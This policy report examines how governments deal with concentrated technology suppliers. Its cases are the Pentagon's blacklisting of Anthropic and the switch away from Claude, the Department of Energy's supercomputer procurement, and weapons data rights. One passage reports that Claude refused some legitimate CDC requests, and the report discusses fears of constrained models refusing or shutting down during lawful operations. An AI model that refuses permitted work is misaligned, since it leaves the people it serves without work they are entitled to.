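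The judges also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin considered one such incident, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Katsas thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed, whereas Lin noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use and that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

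The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the laws' wording cannot explain why. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. Michael had complained in his memo that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted only because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Both courts were judging decisions made by the same man on the same day, so it is hard to see how both can be right about his motive.

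The Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's order blocks Hegseth's wider boycott and the orders to drop Anthropic at eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

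### What the switch took

Replacing the model itself was the easy part. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that taking one model out and installing another was simple, and the magazine estimated that it took minutes. The Pentagon already had practice because an installed Claude model never changes. For each upgrade, the department had to test and approve a new model, then replace the old one with it.

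OpenAI had a deal within hours, but approval takes longer because any replacement must pass strict security reviews before it can run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that installing even Microsoft Office takes months. Staff also had to disconnect Claude separately from each program that used it.

Users then had to learn the new model's weaknesses. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. This would most affect people who had built the most elaborate ways of working around Claude.

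In June 2026, Michael said the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of the transition, according to MeriTalk. He said OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were replacing Claude on classified networks with minimal disruption. Between 49% and 65% of the 180 days allowed had passed by then, so the work was on schedule or slightly ahead. But Michael had led the negotiations and written the risk memo, so he had reason to present the change as painless. It is also unclear what he was counting. Moving two thirds of user accounts would be a much smaller achievement than moving two thirds of the programs built around Claude, and the Pentagon may well have left the hardest systems until last. MeriTalk later gave the removal deadline as 29 September, four weeks after the original 180 days would have ended.

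The military could not stop using Claude at once, even though Hegseth had called the designation effective immediately. Bloomberg Government reported that it was still using Claude in operations against Iran in early March. Hegseth had banned the Pentagon's contractors from dealing with Anthropic but told the company to keep supplying the Pentagon itself for up to six months, which is probably the clearest sign of how much the department depended on Claude.

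Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Both agencies probably used Claude mainly as a separate tool, with little other software built around it.

Lockheed Martin said it expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single model supplier (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). But trade associations told Lin that other contractors had to re-engineer products and did not know what to do about work that Claude had already helped produce.

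### The case for the Pentagon

In a democracy, voters choose who commands the armed forces, and legislatures and courts decide what those people may do. A supplier's terms of use add limits that nobody voted for. Those limits can also be vague. Officers planning a lawful intelligence operation might disagree with Anthropic about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and they might need an answer within minutes. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

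A supplier can pose a danger without bad intentions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty simply by reserving control over lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, expressing concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). It concluded that the president and the defense secretary must weigh that risk against the others.

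Vendor concentration strengthens this argument, because one company's refusal is only an inconvenience if a commander can choose among five models. When Claude was the only model on the classified cloud, Anthropic's terms in practice governed all military use of such AI on secret networks.

The technical evidence is weaker. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. He left that claim out of his next declaration, a week later, and the government's lawyers came to rely instead on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon decides when to install new versions and tests them first. A model's training can still lead it to refuse a request, but the government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than that of any other "black box" model. Claude's replacements might also refuse requests, because an "any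 lawful use" clause limits what the supplier may forbid without changing how the model behaves.

### The case for the limits

Anthropic's defenders point out that the limits were in its terms all along. The Pentagon accepted them for about two years, during which it gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. Nobody in the litigation disputed the Pentagon's right to go to another supplier if it disliked the terms.

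The limits also covered two risks that a developer may understand better than its customer. Anthropic had tested Claude and knew how it failed, and a manufacturer normally acts responsibly when it warns against using its product for something the product can't do safely. On surveillance, the law may be decades older than the technology, and the agency that wants to do the surveillance is usually the first to decide what the law allows.

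The argument about deterrence rests on the size of the punishment. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of the nearly $20 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course to earn, so losing it would not have deterred the company much. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company argued in its request for a rehearing that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Smaller companies would find such a punishment harder to survive, so they would have more reason to set no limits at all.

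The evidence of deterrence is mixed so far. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate about risks. Yet OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, and it amended its deal with the Pentagon to strengthen them after a backlash from its staff and the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI therefore still obtained some limits after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, although pressure from employees and customers may be weaker next time.

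A supplier's limits are a weak safeguard because the company can drop them when its finances or leadership change. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach of its limits only if somebody told it.

The two sides' arguments partly concern different decisions. The need for elected control is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose a supplier that accepts its terms. It is a much weaker reason for a boycott of Anthropic's unrelated business, for which the government admitted it had no legal authority. The designations are harder to judge. The Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that existing rules gave the department ways to deal with it.

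### How locked in was the Pentagon?

The Pentagon demanded the new terms, so the dispute was not a case of hold-up by the supplier. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions despite its strong position on the classified cloud. When it refused to drop the last two, it lost the Pentagon as a customer within days.

The case suggests that a determined buyer can replace an AI model in months if rivals of similar quality are available. That is much quicker than the migrations that cloud customers describe. Most of the delay came from security approvals, connections to other software and staff habits. A government can reduce the first two in advance by approving several models and by building its programs so that any of them will fit. (An openly released model on the government's own machines could serve as another fallback.)

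But the Pentagon had advantages that most public bodies lack. It is an enormous customer with its own testing staff, it had the president's support, and OpenAI was ready to take over the work. A city council could not expect a competitor to offer a deal the same evening. The replacements' performance is also uncertain. Michael's claim of minimal disruption does not establish whether analysts make more mistakes with them, which an independent evaluation would need to measure.

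The transition is almost no evidence about lock-in to chips or clouds, because the Pentagon did not have to change either. Palantir could replace the model inside its software, and officials did not have to move the department's records to another company's data centres or rewrite programs for a different accelerator. If the dispute had been with Palantir or a cloud provider, six months would probably have been far too short to switch. One of the replacements, Gemini, comes from Google, a hyperscaler that supplies the Pentagon at more than one layer, so the change may even have increased the department's dependence on that company.

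Easier switching can improve safety when the buyer wants safeguards, but in this case the supplier wanted them, and competition gave the buyer a way to avoid them. Being able to change suppliers gives a government more control over its technology. Whether that makes the public safer depends on how the government uses that control and who oversees it.

### Who checked the decision?

Section 3252 requires the defense secretary to tell the relevant congressional committees, before making a designation, which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees. Judge Lin noted in the order that none of them discussed any alternatives, and that Congress did not ask for more information. A group of former defense and intelligence officials wrote to lawmakers to object. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the armed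 services and intelligence committees, called the designation "a dangerous misuse" of the law, but one senator's criticism does not have the force of a hearing or a subpoena.

A check inside the Pentagon failed as well. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before the department excludes a supplier. Michael did it instead. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation. So the man negotiating with Anthropic also judged whether it was a threat. The agencies that had vetted the company gave him little evidence of a threat, since the department had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March. The Pentagon later said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

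Lin's account does not mention any involvement by an inspector general. An inspector general could have examined both the designation and whether the military had kept to the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons while using Claude, a question neither court had to decide.

The courts provided most of the oversight, and only because Anthropic sued. The lawsuits revealed Michael's memo, his friendly email of 4 March and the change in his evidence about shutting Claude down. Anthropic was then worth $380 billion and could afford to fight in two courts at once. A small supplier might have accepted the Pentagon's terms or left quietly, and either way the public would have learned much less.

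## What does supercomputer procurement show about governments' influence on suppliers?

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other companies already sold similar models. The US Department of Energy has no ready-made replacement if a supplier of its largest supercomputers fails to deliver, because it orders them years before their chips exist. But few public buyers can match the strengths of its laboratories, which have run such machines for decades, employ specialists in every part of them, and spend hundreds of millions of dollars at a time.

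### Three laboratories, one tender

CORAL was a joint purchase by the department's laboratories at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore. Two of its project directors explained the plan to a government advisory committee in *Acquisition of the next generation Leadership Systems* (Coghlan and Bland, 2014). The laboratories would publish one call for bids, choose two designs, pay for engineering work on each, and then sign three contracts for machines, one per laboratory. They wanted delivery in 2017 or 2018. Vendors would answer one call instead of three, and the laboratories could pool their research money and deal with vendors "with one voice".

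The laboratories kept the list of absolute requirements short so that vendors with very different designs could bid. Most of their specifications were targets that they and the vendors reasonably believed the engineering work could reach. They asked for a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops, a power draw of no more than 20 megawatts, and an average of six days between failures that needed human attention. They cared most about how fast a machine would run their own scientific programs.

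Eight technical teams reviewed the bids for three weeks. Each had three people from every CORAL laboratory and one from Los Alamos or Sandia, which makes 80 specialists if nobody sat on two teams. A buying team then chose the pair of proposals that together offered the best value. Diversity was one of its criteria, so it could reject a good bid for being too similar to a better one.

The winners first did non-recurring engineering, one-off design work that the laboratories paid for before any machine existed. Staff from all three laboratories reviewed the milestones. Each laboratory then used the results to decide whether to go ahead with its machine, and if it did, the targets became binding. The finished computer still had to pass acceptance tests. In a later tender, the prime contractor would be paid only at acceptance, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication.

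This procedure is a practical way to deal with Hart's problem of what contracts leave out. Nobody in 2014 could fully specify a 2018 machine, so the laboratories paid to learn more and fixed the details while they could still refuse to buy. They also saw the design as it developed, whereas FedRAMP's reviewers struggled to get diagrams of a finished product. But the laboratories were the buyers, so this was not independent oversight.

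### The rule about architectures

Oak Ridge and Argonne had to buy computers with different architectures, according to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fact sheet. Livermore could use either design. Coghlan and Bland expected the rule to make vendors compete on price and ideas, and to support a healthy supercomputer industry, which the Department of Energy considered important for national competitiveness. The rule would also limit the damage if a technology was late or failed, or if a vendor changed its priorities, lost staff or ran into financial trouble. If something catastrophic happened to one design, the laboratories could switch to the other.

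They defined architecture loosely, however, so the rule did not require two integrators. Machines could differ in processors, memory, network, software or vendors, with either a few large differences or many small ones.

In the first round, Oak Ridge and Livermore bought Summit and Sierra, which IBM built with NVIDIA accelerators, and Argonne ordered Aurora from Intel and Cray. The second round, CORAL-2, was for exascale machines, roughly ten times as fast as the first round's minimum. *DOE Shifts Exascale Plans into High Gear* (Feldman, 2018) reported that the department would spend up to $1.8 billion on two or three of them, at $400 million to $600 million each. It also reported that Oak Ridge's machine had to differ from Argonne's. Feldman thought the most likely bidders were IBM, Intel, Cray and HPE.

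The Next Platform's *CORAL-2* records that by August 2019 Cray was to build all three of the first exascale systems. Cray was the prime contractor for two of them, and Intel was the prime contractor for Aurora. HPE bought Cray later that year, so two of Feldman's four likely bidders became one company. The department had kept to its rule, because Aurora uses Intel accelerators and Oak Ridge's Frontier and Livermore's El Capitan use AMD's, but all three machines depended on the same integrator.

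An invented example shows how much protection that leaves. Suppose a new accelerator has a 20% chance of being years late, an integrator has a 10% chance of causing the same delay, and these risks are independent. If two laboratories buy different accelerators from one integrator, both machines will be late if the integrator fails, or if it succeeds and both chip makers fail:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20² = 0.136

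| What the two machines share | Chance that both are late |
|---|---|
| Accelerator and integrator | 28% |
| Integrator only | 13.6% |
| Neither | 7.8% |

With these numbers, a second chip maker removes about half the risk, and a second integrator would remove about two fifths of what remains.

### What a second architecture was worth

Under the CORAL plan, Argonne was due to have its machine by 2018. The department later rescheduled Aurora as an exascale system for 2021, expecting it to be the country's first. insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025) reported that it opened in January 2025. By then it was the third-fastest machine in the world, behind El Capitan and Frontier.

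Frontier reached an exaflop in 2022. If Oak Ridge had also bought Intel's accelerators, the department would probably have had no exascale machine for open research until 2025. The rule may not be the only reason Oak Ridge chose differently, because the lab had used GPUs since 2012 and Feldman thought it unlikely to change course anyway. But the rule did prevent the department from ordering both machines with the design that turned out to be late.

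The second architecture helped Argonne much less. Argonne's users could apply for time on Frontier, but demand for the two centres' machines was already three times the supply in 2014, and programs written for Intel's accelerators needed adapting for AMD's. CORAL-2 also gave Argonne the option of ordering an entirely new computer, but it stayed with Intel and waited. The rule protected the department from having every large machine late at once, but did not make it easy for a laboratory to leave a late supplier.

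### Why the integrators withdrew

The terms that protected the laboratories were hard on the companies. A prime contractor promised a machine years in advance, depended on chips that other firms had not yet finished, and was paid at the end. By 2023, The Next Platform wrote, IBM had lost money on such machines and given up the role, and Intel no longer wanted it either. The publication saw no chance for Atos or Fujitsu to sell to American government laboratories, and it did not expect the cloud companies to work at cost. It could hardly imagine anyone but HPE bidding for the next large machines at Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, and suggested that the government might have to create a second bidder.

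Both laboratories tried to attract new companies. Berkeley dropped peak speed from its requirements. Oak Ridge said it would consider an upgrade of Frontier, a computer housed at another organization's site, or separate bids for storage. The forecast proved half right, since HPE won Oak Ridge's order but Dell won Berkeley's in 2025 with a machine based on NVIDIA's chips. The department therefore has a second integrator again, though HPE still has most of the work, including both new machines for Los Alamos.

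### Sharing a machine with its maker

Oak Ridge's new supercomputer, Discovery, will use AMD accelerators and arrive in 2028, a year later than the laboratory originally requested. The Department of Energy announced Discovery in October 2025, on the same day as Lux, a smaller AMD machine at the same laboratory. *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes only Discovery as a competitive procurement, and Lux as a co-investment with private partners, who share its computing power.

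According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025), AMD leads the Lux supercomputer project and HPE built the machine, which uses Oracle's cloud infrastructure. The laboratory operates Lux for the Department of Energy. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one hour on a server with eight accelerators). Half of that time is for the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. The other half is for AMD's own development and testing and for paying customers, some of whom AMD will bring in.

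Oak Ridge National Laboratory sells the paid half of the computing time in blocks of at least 175,000 node-hours over six months. That half totals 875,000 node-hours in the same period, enough for five customers buying the minimum if AMD uses none of it. A university group that wants a few thousand node-hours would have to get them through the Genesis Mission.

The following day, the department announced a similar partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle for two supercomputers at Argonne: Equinox, with 10,000 NVIDIA accelerators, and Solstice, with 100,000. Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to its cloud computing. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* refers to shared investment and computing power, but doesn't give a price or specify how either will be divided.

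| | Discovery | Lux | Equinox and Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier chosen by | Competitive procurement | Partnership | Partnership |
| Who pays | The department | The department and AMD, in undisclosed shares | Government and industry, in undisclosed shares |
| Who owns the hardware | Not in the announcements | Not in the announcements | Not in the announcements |
| Who gets the capacity | Researchers, through the laboratory | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for AMD and paying customers | Government and industry, in undisclosed shares |
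| Status in early December 2026 | Due in 2028 | Running | Equinox was due in 2026, and its status is unclear; Solstice has no published date |

The only published sum for Oak Ridge is "more than $1 billion" of public and private money for Discovery and Lux together. Traditional purchases can be complicated too. Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018) reported that Oak Ridge planned to lease its CORAL-2 machine from a third party and eventually own it. But that plan was in the public tender documents. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, could not establish who was paying for Solstice or even where it would be located. Lockwood thinks Equinox will be a section of Oracle's cloud inside Argonne's data centre, in which case Argonne might be renting a machine in its own building.

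The department's main argument for co-investment is speed. It promised Lux for early 2026, but StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* describes the machine as still under construction in July, with the first funded projects expected in October. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported on 20 November that Lux was live, more than half a year late but only 13 months after the announcement. Discovery will take about five years from the laboratory's first technical requirements. This comparison favors Lux because it uses accelerators that AMD was already selling, while AMD had yet to release Discovery's.

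Equinox may also have been delayed. NVIDIA expected it in the first half of 2026, while the laboratory promised it only for sometime that year.

Co-investment gives a supplier its own reason to keep a machine working. AMD's engineers and customers, for example, will depend on Lux. But co-investment also weakens the buyer's usual threat, which is to withhold payment until the computer passes its tests. A laboratory that shares a computer with its supplier may have to negotiate over repairs, monitoring software or changes in who gets time on it. An outside auditor would need to see the agreement to tell whether Oak Ridge has this problem, because that depends on who owns Lux and what the agreement leaves open.

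### The shortage of double precision

Government laboratories also need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI mostly doesn't use. This format, called double precision or FP64, keeps about 16 significant digits, while 32-bit single precision keeps about seven. In single precision, 100,000,000 plus 1 is still 100,000,000, so a simulation that adds millions of tiny changes to a large number can lose all of them.

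AI models tolerate much more rounding and often use 8 or even 4 bits per number. Lux can reach 317 petaflops in double precision and 20 exaflops with 8-bit numbers, which is 63 times as many calculations a second. Chip makers therefore have a strong commercial reason to devote chip space to low-precision circuits.

Sandia National Laboratories' work includes simulating what happens when one nuclear warhead explodes near another. In May 2026 its managers told Reuters journalist Nellis that they were increasingly unsure where they would find chips for such work. AI had made chips scarce, and chip analyst Ian Cutress said the double-precision performance of NVIDIA's forthcoming Rubin accelerator had declined by some measures. AMD was still making a version of its chips for science.

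Sandia has been testing an alternative from NextSilicon, an Israeli start-up. NextSilicon's chip supports double precision, reconfigures itself to suit each program, and uses less time and energy moving data to and from memory. In May it passed a set of general supercomputing tests. Sandia was due to decide in the autumn whether to try it on harder problems that resemble its nuclear work. It is unclear what the laboratory decided.

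Los Alamos now has a NextSilicon system too, but with only four accelerators, compared with 128 at Sandia, according to ServerNews' *LANL испытает ускорители Maverick-2* (2026). NextSilicon reports that its chip matches current GPUs on one scientific benchmark while using half the power. It has also written software that converts existing programs, including those for NVIDIA's CUDA, to run on the chip. If the conversion works on the laboratories' own programs, it would remove much of the work of switching suppliers. The department's two systems are still tests, so it does not yet have a working second supplier.

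NVIDIA first responded to Sandia's worries in general terms. Daniel Ernst, who oversees its supercomputing products, told Nellis that the company remained committed to science and wanted a balanced chip for simulation and AI. Davison (2026) reported in *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* that in June NVIDIA advertised native double precision as a strength of its Vera Rubin platform.

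NVIDIA gave a more substantial answer in November. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) describes an accelerator for scientific work with more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the standard Rubin. NVIDIA plans to ship it in 2028. *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has not disclosed the chip's double-precision speed, memory, power use or price. Without those details, Sandia cannot yet tell whether the chip would solve its problem.

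"Native" means the chip has circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. Emulation instead uses software to split each number into several low-precision pieces, multiply them on the AI circuits and add up the results. Kampman (2026), in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*, reports AMD's argument that the main emulation method suits less than 10% of scientific computing work and triples memory use. AMD is promoting its own native chip, the MI430X, which Discovery will use, so the laboratories would be wise to check the 10% figure on their own programs.

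The laboratories' complaints may have influenced NVIDIA, but the company's stated reason for the new chip is commercial. Its vice president Ian Buck said AI agents working on science and engineering need fast simulations to test ideas. Competition from AMD is another likely reason. If AMD had also stopped making chips for science, Sandia would have had little to bargain with beyond a start-up's test system.

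### Who controls the scheduler

A job scheduler is the program that shares a supercomputer among its users. A researcher might request 400 servers for two days. The scheduler puts the job in a queue, starts it when enough servers are free, and records who used what and for how long. Slurm is among the most widely used schedulers. In December 2025 NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the company that develops it.

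The scheduler's records are basic evidence for anyone checking how a public machine is used. On Lux, which runs Slurm alongside Kubernetes, they could show whether the Genesis Mission received its half of the machine's time. They could also show that someone had used 3,200 accelerators for eighteen days, possibly for an AI training run large enough to interest a safety institute, but they would not show what the model was for.

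Slurm also makes it easier to change supplier. Researchers write job instructions using Slurm commands and can reuse most of them on another Slurm machine with different chips. NVIDIA now leads Slurm's development, and customers of its main competitor, AMD, rely on the software. If Slurm worked poorly on AMD's accelerators, a laboratory that moved to AMD would face more faults or have to rewrite its job instructions for another scheduler.

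In April 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defense and energy secretaries about her concern that NVIDIA could put its own chips first when fixing faults and adding features in Slurm, and let the software's support for other chips decline (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Raises National Security Concerns With NVIDIA’s Acquisition of Critical Software*, 2026). She asked them to explain by 5 May how far their departments depended on NVIDIA, whether they had sought commitments to keep critical software open source, and how they planned to preserve competition.

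When NVIDIA announced the purchase, it promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral. Slurm's licence also lets anyone copy and change the code, and NVIDIA cannot take back the versions already released. Warren's claim that the purchase turns free software into a proprietary product therefore goes too far. The department's laboratories could maintain their own version, but they would need programmers who know the code well, and many of those now work for NVIDIA.

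Her concern about priorities is stronger. NVIDIA could keep all of Slurm's code public and still fix faults that affect its own chips within days while taking months to fix those that affect AMD's. Outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate neglect from a shortage of staff. A support contract that set the same deadlines for every maker's chips would give the laboratories terms they could enforce.

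### Where the bargaining power went

The Department of Energy has influenced what companies make. Sandia began urging Intel, AMD and NVIDIA to work on liquid cooling more than ten years ago, when the idea was exotic, and it is now common. CORAL's engineering contracts let the laboratories pay for development they wanted and reject poor results. These methods worked best with companies that needed the business. The Next Platform wrote in 2023 that AMD had "most definitely" needed the government as an investment partner for Frontier and El Capitan, but doubted that it still did.

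NVIDIA needed the laboratories even less. By 2023 it earned so much from AI that, according to the same account, doubling its sales for scientific computing would have made almost no difference to its revenue. Kelly (2026), in *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, reported in August that NVIDIA's data-centre revenue had grown by another 117% in a year. A laboratory's order still brings prestige and expert criticism, but a chip maker can do without them when demand exceeds its supply.

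The department lost influence without any obvious decline in its expertise, mainly because its suppliers found much larger customers and partly because it bargained so hard. Low margins and payment on acceptance saved public money on each machine but helped drive away companies that might have bid for the next one. It might have been worth paying more to keep IBM or Intel as a second integrator. With co-investment, the department offers companies computing time as well as money, which may attract them but leaves less computing time for its own researchers.

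CORAL is better evidence about governments' ability to switch suppliers and obtain features than about their ability to obtain audits. The laboratories used their influence mainly to get speed, reliability, low power use and a good price. Coghlan and Bland list seven criteria for choosing the winners, including diversity, risk and supplier attributes, but not access to firmware or source code. Vendors might have agreed to such access in 2014, when they still wanted the department's money for their next generation of chips, but it would probably be harder to get now.

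## What does weapons procurement show about data rights and second suppliers?

The US military has argued with its suppliers for about forty years over who may see the drawings and manuals needed to repair what it buys. Auditors have published much of that history, including a rare case in which the government paid to create a second supplier.

### From 51 contractors to five

According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of US "aerospace and defense prime contractors" fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. The five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The department also lists other companies with main contracts, such as Huntington Ingalls, a shipbuilder, and Oshkosh, which makes military trucks. The department's counts for individual types of weapon are more informative than this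 total.

| US contractors | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the mergers followed the budget cuts at the end of the Cold War. A company that loses a contest for a new aircraft may wait many years for the next, and it cannot always afford to keep its designers and factory idle. The main argument for consolidation is that a merged company can spread its fixed costs over more orders, and that some of the separate companies would have left the market anyway. The Department of Defense also concedes that studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher programme prices. It worries more about shortages, weaker innovation and reliance on a single factory. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative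 think tank, wants the Pentagon to attract more bidders but warns against creating competition artificially.

AI suppliers have become concentrated for different reasons than weapons contractors did, and while demand for their products grew. The Pentagon is often the only customer for a weapon, so its orders can keep a company in business and its opinion matters when two contractors want to merge. Governments have much less influence over NVIDIA.

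### What a government may do with a drawing

Data rights are the government's licence to use and share the technical information needed to maintain or rebuild what it bought. They depend mainly on who paid for the development.

| Licence | When it applies | What the government may do with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use them for any purpose and give them to anyone |
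| Government purpose rights | The government and the company shared the cost | Share them with other firms, but only for government work |
| Limited rights (restricted rights for software) | The company paid | Use them internally, but generally not give them to a competitor |
| Specially negotiated licence | Both sides agree to it | Whatever they agreed |
| Commercial licence | The company sells the product to the public | Usually no more than other customers may do |

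Congress made two important exceptions. Whoever paid, the military gets unlimited rights to data describing a part's size, connections and performance, which another company can use to design a substitute. It also gets unlimited rights to data for operation, maintenance, installation and training, but not to "detailed manufacturing or process data". Maintenance data and manufacturing data overlap. A mechanic restoring a damaged coating, for example, may need to know how the manufacturer applied it. In *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked Congress to clarify the rule.

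Data rights are useful only if the government has also ordered the documents they cover and knows that it owns the rights. The Air Force's F-15 programme once used an experimental tool to search its old contracts and found that it already had full rights to a part that was causing trouble.

The division by funding can also leave gaps. If public money paid for most of a vehicle but the manufacturer paid to develop one pump itself, the government may share every drawing except the pump's. Officials call this "Swiss cheese" data rights. A rival cannot bid to maintain the whole vehicle without the missing drawings.

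The best time to obtain data rights is before the first contract is awarded, while several companies are competing for it. The Pentagon is not allowed to require rights beyond the standard ones as a condition of an award, but it can give a higher score to bidders that offer them. After the award, only the winner has the drawings, and anyone who receives them could compete with it for decades of repair work. The winner will therefore tend to include the profit it expects to lose in its price for the drawings.

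The Army's Stryker armoured vehicle shows how timing affects whether a buyer gets the data it wants. The Army tried for years to get unlimited data rights for the basic vehicle and failed, so in 2024 it gave the original contractor a five-year support contract, without competition, for about $534 million. When the Army bought a new gun system for the same vehicle, it scored bidders partly on the data they offered, and it got a complete set.

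The Stryker's problem is common. GAO cites a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes that were already maintaining their weapons. Half of those that responded lacked data or rights, which hindered competition or repairs by the government's own staff. Nearly half said the supplier's asking price for the missing material was not fair and reasonable. This supports the prediction that terms become more expensive after the award, though the programmes were judging prices they had an interest in lowering.

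Contractors have a serious case for keeping their designs private. A company that developed a valve with its own money would have little reason to do so again if the Pentagon gave the drawings to a rival that had spent nothing. Some companies refuse to bid when a contract demands too much intellectual property. The government also wastes money if it buys drawings for every part, and nobody knows at the start which parts will fail in twenty years.

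The Navy reached a compromise on data rights when it ordered its last F/A-18 fighters. It can share some of the data freely. For other data, the manufacturer gets the first chance at any work on new or safety-critical parts, and the Navy can go elsewhere if the manufacturer declines.

Data rights offer less protection to a buyer of computers. Private money paid for most of the technology in an accelerator, so the funding rule would give a government few rights to the design. Even with a full set of drawings, the government could not make the chip, and the design would be out of date long before a new factory opened. Data on connections and maintenance would be more useful, for example to replace a failed network switch or to let another firm service the machine. The lesson about timing applies fully to computers. The Department of Defense is moving towards the computer buyer's position. Commercial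 products have made up more than 88% of its new awards since 2011, which it says has increased competition but weakened its access to detailed designs.

### What the Pentagon cannot do with its F-35s

Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter and Pratt & Whitney makes its engine. The American military has more than 800 F-35s, and GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) estimates the cost of keeping the American fleet running until 2088 at $1.6 trillion. The aircraft were fit to fly at least one of their missions 67% of the time in fiscal year 2021, but only 44% of the time by 2025, when they could fly all their missions 25% of the time.

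Missing technical data is one of several causes, and it makes some of the others harder to fix. The programme also bought too few spare parts, built up its repair depots too slowly and let corrosion spread. In 2025, the Air Force accepted new aircraft that could not fly missions because their software was late.

For example, military mechanics lack the data to repair serious corrosion without a contractor, and they told GAO that there are too few contractors to keep up. The programme office planned projects that would have let mechanics do more themselves, but many never started because the data cost too much or negotiations with the vendors took too long. Without the data, the government also cannot invite other firms to compete for much of the work. The documents it has bought go out of date, so the programme pays for access to the contractor's computer systems to see the current versions.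 A department that can read its logs only through a cloud company's website has a similar problem.

The government also does not know what individual spare parts cost, how many it has bought or where they all are. This is largely its own fault. In 2012 the programme decided that the government would own all parts not yet installed in an aircraft, but it made no plan to track them. It also failed to enforce a contract term that required the contractor to report on the government property it held. Better data rights would not have helped, because the programme office did not use the right it already had.

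The contractor's strong position affects how the government pays it. From 2020 to 2023, Lockheed Martin earned more than $55 million in bonuses tied to the share of time aircraft could fly all their missions. The contract let the two sides adjust the measured rate for problems outside the company's control, such as maintenance the military had put off. GAO found that the reasons for these adjustments appeared valid, but estimated that the unadjusted rates would have earned the company only $30 million. The bonus targets were also well below what the armed services needed. Officials explained that the services wanted more than contractors thought possible, and that the contractor has "a lot of leverage in negotiations".

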